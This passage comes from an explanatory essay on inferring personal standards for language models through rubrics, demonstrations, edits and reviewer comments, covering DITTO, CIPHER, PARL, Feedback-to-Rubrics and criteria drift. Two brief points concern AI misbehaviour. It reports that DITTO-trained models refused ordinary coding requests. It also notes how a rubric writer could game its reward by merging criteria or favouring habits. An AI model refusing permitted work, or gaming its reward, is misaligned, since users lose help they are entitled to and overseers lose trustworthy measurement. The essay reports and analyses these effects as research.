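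Another of their findings, which depends less on the panel's judgement, is that an answer that failed one core criterion and satisfied everything else would still keep 95% of the score on average. This is largely because the rubrics are long, since missing one of 20 equally weighted criteria lowers the score by only 5%.

Aich and colleagues list merging criteria as a defect, but ProRubric does it on purpose. A merged criterion can be harder to judge consistently, but it prevents an answer from earning points for isolated parts, so whether merging helps may depend on whether the parts belong together. Merging also raised the average relevance of the criteria, one of the 17 measurements, so a program rewarded for writing relevant criteria could learn to merge them indiscriminately. Aich and colleagues did not train models on the damaged rubrics, so they could not say which defects a model would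 exploit most.

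## Inferring one person's standards from their own work and comments

A rubric for medical answers should suit most doctors, but many people want a language model to meet their own standards. There is usually little evidence of those standards, perhaps ten emails, a few edited drafts or one reviewer's comments on a dozen documents. With so few examples, it is hard to tell whether a pattern in them is just a habit or a preference, meaning something the person would choose or would approve of in someone else's work.

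Suppose a reviewer's last five emails are all short. She may value brevity, or she may have been busy. Assume that if she values brevity, she writes short emails 95% of the time, and if she doesn't, she writes them 95% of the time on busy days and 30% on quiet ones. If all five emails come from busy days, both explanations predict them equally well. A short email from a quiet day favours brevity by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3 to 1, and a long one favours the other explanation by 0.70 / 0.05, or 14 to 1. But we can rarely tell from an email how busy its author was.

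The difference matters because an assistant is never short of time. If the reviewer was only busy, she may want it to write the longer emails she didn't have time to write. A comment like "cut this to two lines" next to a colleague's long email would be better evidence that she prefers short emails, since a lack of time to write doesn't explain it.

### A few texts against the model's own attempts

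Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, adapt a model to one person using fewer than ten texts. Their method, DITTO, assumes that the person would prefer each of these texts to anything the model writes for the same prompt:

1. Briefly fine-tune the model on the person's texts.
2. Have the model write its own answers to the same prompts.
3. Train it with direct preference optimisation on pairs in which the person's text is the preferred answer.
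4. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

A handful of texts can produce any number of preference pairs this way. Most pairs compare the person's texts with the model's latest answers, 20% compare them with answers from earlier versions, and 10% compare a later version's answers with an earlier version's, which assumes that the model is improving. As with a critic trained on expert and learner outputs, any feature that distinguishes the person's texts from the model's can raise the implied reward, even if the person doesn't care about it.

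Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 people, with seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to a real one by the same person. DITTO, applied to the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, won 72% of its comparisons on emails and blog posts and 83% on news articles. Ordinary fine-tuning won 57% and 74%. This test measures resemblance to a person's writing, so copying a habit counts as much as matching a preference.

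In a second experiment, sixteen participants, many of them PhD students accustomed to prompting language models, each wrote four example emails, two for each of two tasks. The same participants then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the same emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4, shown the same emails | 51.6% |
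| GPT-4, with instructions the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, given only the task | 27.3% |

This is good evidence that a few examples can convey what a person wants, perhaps better than the person's own instructions. But the participants wrote these emails to serve as examples. They could start from a GPT-4 draft and often changed nearly half of it, so their emails probably reflect their preferences better than messages written quickly at work would.

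Some of DITTO's advantage may also be unrelated to individual preferences. GPT-4's emails contained more stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well", which many people would want removed. Showing participants emails from a model trained on someone else's examples would have revealed how much of the advantage was personal, but none of the five methods was trained this way.

After training with DITTO, the models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues treat this as forgetting, and they did measure some loss of coding ability. But the wording of the refusals suggests that the models may also have picked up the limitations of the people they were imitating, which someone who only wants emails in their own voice wouldn't want. The researchers removed the problem by switching off the personal training for requests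 that didn't need it.

The researchers also compared demonstrations with preference pairs. One of them wrote four example emails and labelled 500 pairs of answers from the ordinary model. Training on all 500 pairs did not get the model close to the example emails, because neither answer in a pair resembled what the researcher had in mind. Fine-tuning the model on the examples first made the pairs more useful, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. These results come from one person who knew the method well.

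### Explaining a person's edits

An edit is more specific evidence than a finished text, because it shows both the version the person saw and what they changed. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) gives the name PRELUDE to the task of inferring a written preference from edits. Its algorithm, CIPHER, keeps a growing list of inferred preferences and leaves the language model unchanged.

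Suppose a user turns a summary of an encyclopedia article into bullet points. CIPHER prompts a language model to explain the edit and stores the explanation, perhaps "prefers bullet points", with a numerical representation of the article. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents, merges their stored preferences into one description and includes it in the instructions for the next draft. If the user then changes little or nothing in that draft, CIPHER stores the description again as correct.

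Gao and colleagues tested this over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. For example, one preference was for encyclopedia articles as brief bullet points, and another was for news retold for young children. CIPHER's output needed less editing than that of the methods they compared it with, and its descriptions of the user's preferences were significantly similar to the hidden ones.

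The simulated user made the task easier because it checked whether each draft satisfied its preferences and edited only those that didn't. A real user may leave a poor draft alone for lack of time, and CIPHER would then record the preference behind that draft as correct. Real users also correct factual mistakes, which have nothing to do with taste. Gao and colleagues recognise that people may make edits that are inconsistent with their preferences, but their simulation can't show how much harm this does, because the simulated user has no habits or deadlines.

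### Telling a person from an imitator

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a person's past texts to write a rubric for judging new ones. In their method, PARL, an 8-billion-parameter model reads up to ten of the person's latest texts and writes ten yes-or-no rules that describe them. A filter then discards rules that these texts do not consistently satisfy, and at its strictest setting it discards any rule that even one of the texts fails.

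Reinforcement learning then trains the rule writer to distinguish the person from imitators. It compares another text by the person with texts that five other methods wrote for the same task, four of which used the person's history. Leaving out a constant, the reward is

C × S(real) × σ(20 × (S(real) − S₁)) × … × σ(20 × (S(real) − S₅)).

S(real) is the real text's average score on the rules, S₁ to S₅ are the imitations' scores, and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. C is 1 if at least two rules pass the filter and 0.5 if only one does.

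Suppose a film reviewer thinks that every review should say whether the film is worth the money. She also writes run-on sentences and neglects capital letters. All five imitations say whether the film is worth the money, so on that rule they score 1, as she does. On each of the two quirks, her real review scores 0.9 and every imitation scores 0.5. The reward for a rubric with two rules would be as follows:

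| Rules in the rubric | S(real) | Product of the five comparisons | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two quirks | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| One quirk and "worth the money" | 0.95 | 0.913 | 0.87 |
| "Worth the money" and another standard that all the imitations meet | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.03 |

The rule writer gets almost no credit for describing what the reviewer cares about if the imitators do it too, and it scores slightly higher if it replaces her one real standard with a second quirk. The filter doesn't prevent this, because habits can be at least as consistent as preferences.

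Qiu and colleagues tested PARL on the most recent texts of about 5,500 people. A text passed only if a larger language model judged that it satisfied every rule in its author's rubric.

| Type of text | Person's own text | Best imitation | Written without the person's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

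The rubrics easily separated people's own texts from ones written without their history, but hardly separated them from the best imitations. For Amazon reviews, the pass rate was 0.931 for real texts and 0.905 for the best imitations, so a pass favours the real author by only 1.03 to 1. Training still helped. Before training, the same model's rubrics scored the real text 0.1 points higher than the best imitation on Amazon reviews, and scored the best imitation higher on the other two tasks. The untrained model also produced no usable rules for between a quarter and a half of the people.

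A small gap may not be a weakness. If an imitation meets all of a person's standards, a rubric that captures those standards should pass it. PARL's training counts that as a failure, although the person might be delighted with the text.

The published examples include both habits and likely preferences. One rubric describes an Amazon customer who uses casual language and loose, run-on sentences, and who judges films by entertainment value, pacing and suitability for families. The film criteria sound much more like standards than the writing habits do. The rule writer's instructions are to focus on how people write rather than on their subjects. One sample rule for Reddit describes someone who often starts sentences with a lowercase letter, but that person may well want an assistant to fix the capitals.

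Qiu and colleagues also applied a rule writer trained on other Amazon reviews to people who had reviewed CDs and vinyl records. Its rubrics still distinguished these people from imitators, so the rule writer had learned a general way of finding individual patterns. But this doesn't show whether the patterns are preferences. All the texts came from anonymized public collections, and Qiu and colleagues did not ask the writers whether they agreed with their rubrics. The researchers acknowledge that only the individual can ultimately define their own preferences. A simple check would be to show the film reviewer two versions of a review, one with run-on sentences and one without, and ask which she would rather publish.

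### What comments add

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* avoids part of this problem by learning from comments that experts attach to particular passages of other people's work. A language model reads a set of these comments and writes a first rubric. Each criterion says when it applies, what to point out and how it differs from similar criteria, and includes examples. The method then tests the rubric by using it to predict comments:

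1. Give a model a document, a passage that the expert commented on and the rubric. It writes a comment and names the criteria it used.
2. Have a judge score the comment from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the expert's concern and level of detail.
3. Revise the rubric to correct the mismatches, for example by splitting a criterion that is too broad or adding one for a missed concern.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then keep the rubric that does best on documents set aside for this choice.

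The table shows average scores on other documents that the method had not used:

| Task | No rubric | Three similar past comments | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | 6.62 | 7.08 | 6.72 | 7.31 |

Of the three, the proposals come closest to testing whether the method can infer one person's standards, because a single reviewer wrote all the comments, but the method did worst on them. The gain of 0.42 points is smaller than the variation between repeated runs without a rubric, and the test used only 43 comments on three proposals. The commented passages in the essays averaged six characters, so many comments presumably concerned small language errors that a model can explain without knowing the marker. This probably explains the high essay scores. In the medical chats,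 a language model wrote the comments from existing criteria, so there was no expert's unstated standard to infer.

Even so, the proposal rubric contains criteria that the reviewer's own finished papers would probably not reveal. The first version had five criteria, such as missing citations, marketing language and research questions too broad for a bachelor's thesis. The revised version had nine, including one on whether a study is feasible. The reviewer had asked one student, "Why 50?", and doubted that 50 healthcare and 50 education professionals would help with a bachelor's thesis. A finished paper with 50 participants would not show that its author considers this number unrealistic for a student.

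Comments have three advantages over finished texts as evidence of an expert's standards. They identify the passage at fault, they often give a reason, and they concern work that the expert didn't write. For example, a reviewer who uses marketing language herself can still object to it in a student's proposal.

But a rubric can't capture the thinking behind every comment. One student warned that a model would need a lot of computing power. The reviewer pointed out that the model would need it only for training, which might even be an advantage. The predicted comment, which only praised the student for mentioning the limitation, scored 3 out of 10.

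Comments also reflect the reviewer's habits. A tired reviewer may mark the typos but leave a weak argument alone because explaining the problem would take an hour. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* doesn't test for this, since it shows the model which passages the expert commented on. The model therefore learns what the expert tends to say about a passage, but not which passages the expert would let through or how serious each fault is.

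The clearest evidence that revision can recover a standard comes from six further tasks where the standard was known. Language models wrote both the documents and the comments, basing the comments on experts' rubrics. Revision raised the inferred rubrics' coverage of the experts' criteria from 8.1 to 9.2 out of 10, while their precision fell from 8.0 to 7.8. Real reviewers don't work from a fixed list, and may not apply the same standard to every document.

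### When the standard moves

Shankar and colleagues' *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied developers using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write checks for a model's outputs. The developers changed their criteria as they graded. This criteria drift affects both inferring a person's standard and testing whether the inferred standard is right.

Suppose the newsletter editor grades 100 summaries, of which 40 contain a technical term with an explanation. She rejects the 20 of these that appear in the first half because she dislikes jargon, then decides that explained jargon is fine and accepts the 20 in the second half. If her other 60 grades fit both rules, "no jargon" and "no unexplained jargon" each match 80 of her 100 grades. Held-out grades chosen at random will not separate the two rules, and a learner may conclude that the editor is inconsistent. Grades from the end of the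 session would identify her current standard, if someone recorded the order in which she gave them.

A person's standards can drift, which affects each method differently. If someone adopts a new standard after the fifth of ten texts, PARL's strictest filter will discard that standard because the first five texts break it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat preferences as fixed. CIPHER retrieves preferences by how similar the documents are, not how recent the edits are, so it may merge an abandoned preference with the one that replaced it. Gao and colleagues mention that preferences can change, but their simulated user's preferences never did. DITTO can start again from a few new examples in about 15 minutes, but someone has to notice that the old examples are out of date.

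One reply is that drift is a reason to show people the inferred criteria. An editor who reads the rule "no jargon" can see that it is stricter than she intended and correct it in one step, instead of regrading the 20 summaries she rejected. CIPHER's descriptions suit this because users can read and change them. The 2026 study *iRULER* offers some support, since its participants found flaws in their own criteria when they applied them to real writing. DITTO's participants did slightly worse with instructions they wrote themselves than with examples, but correcting a proposed rule may be easier than writing one from scratch.

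A proposed rule can change the standard it is supposed to describe. If a program tells the editor that she values a confident tone, she may agree because it sounds plausible, then start to grade for it. Her later grades would match the rule even if it was wrong when the program proposed it. To check for this, researchers could show her a mix of rules inferred from her own grades and rules inferred from another editor's. If she accepts both kinds equally often, her approval is weak evidence that the program inferred her standards correctly.
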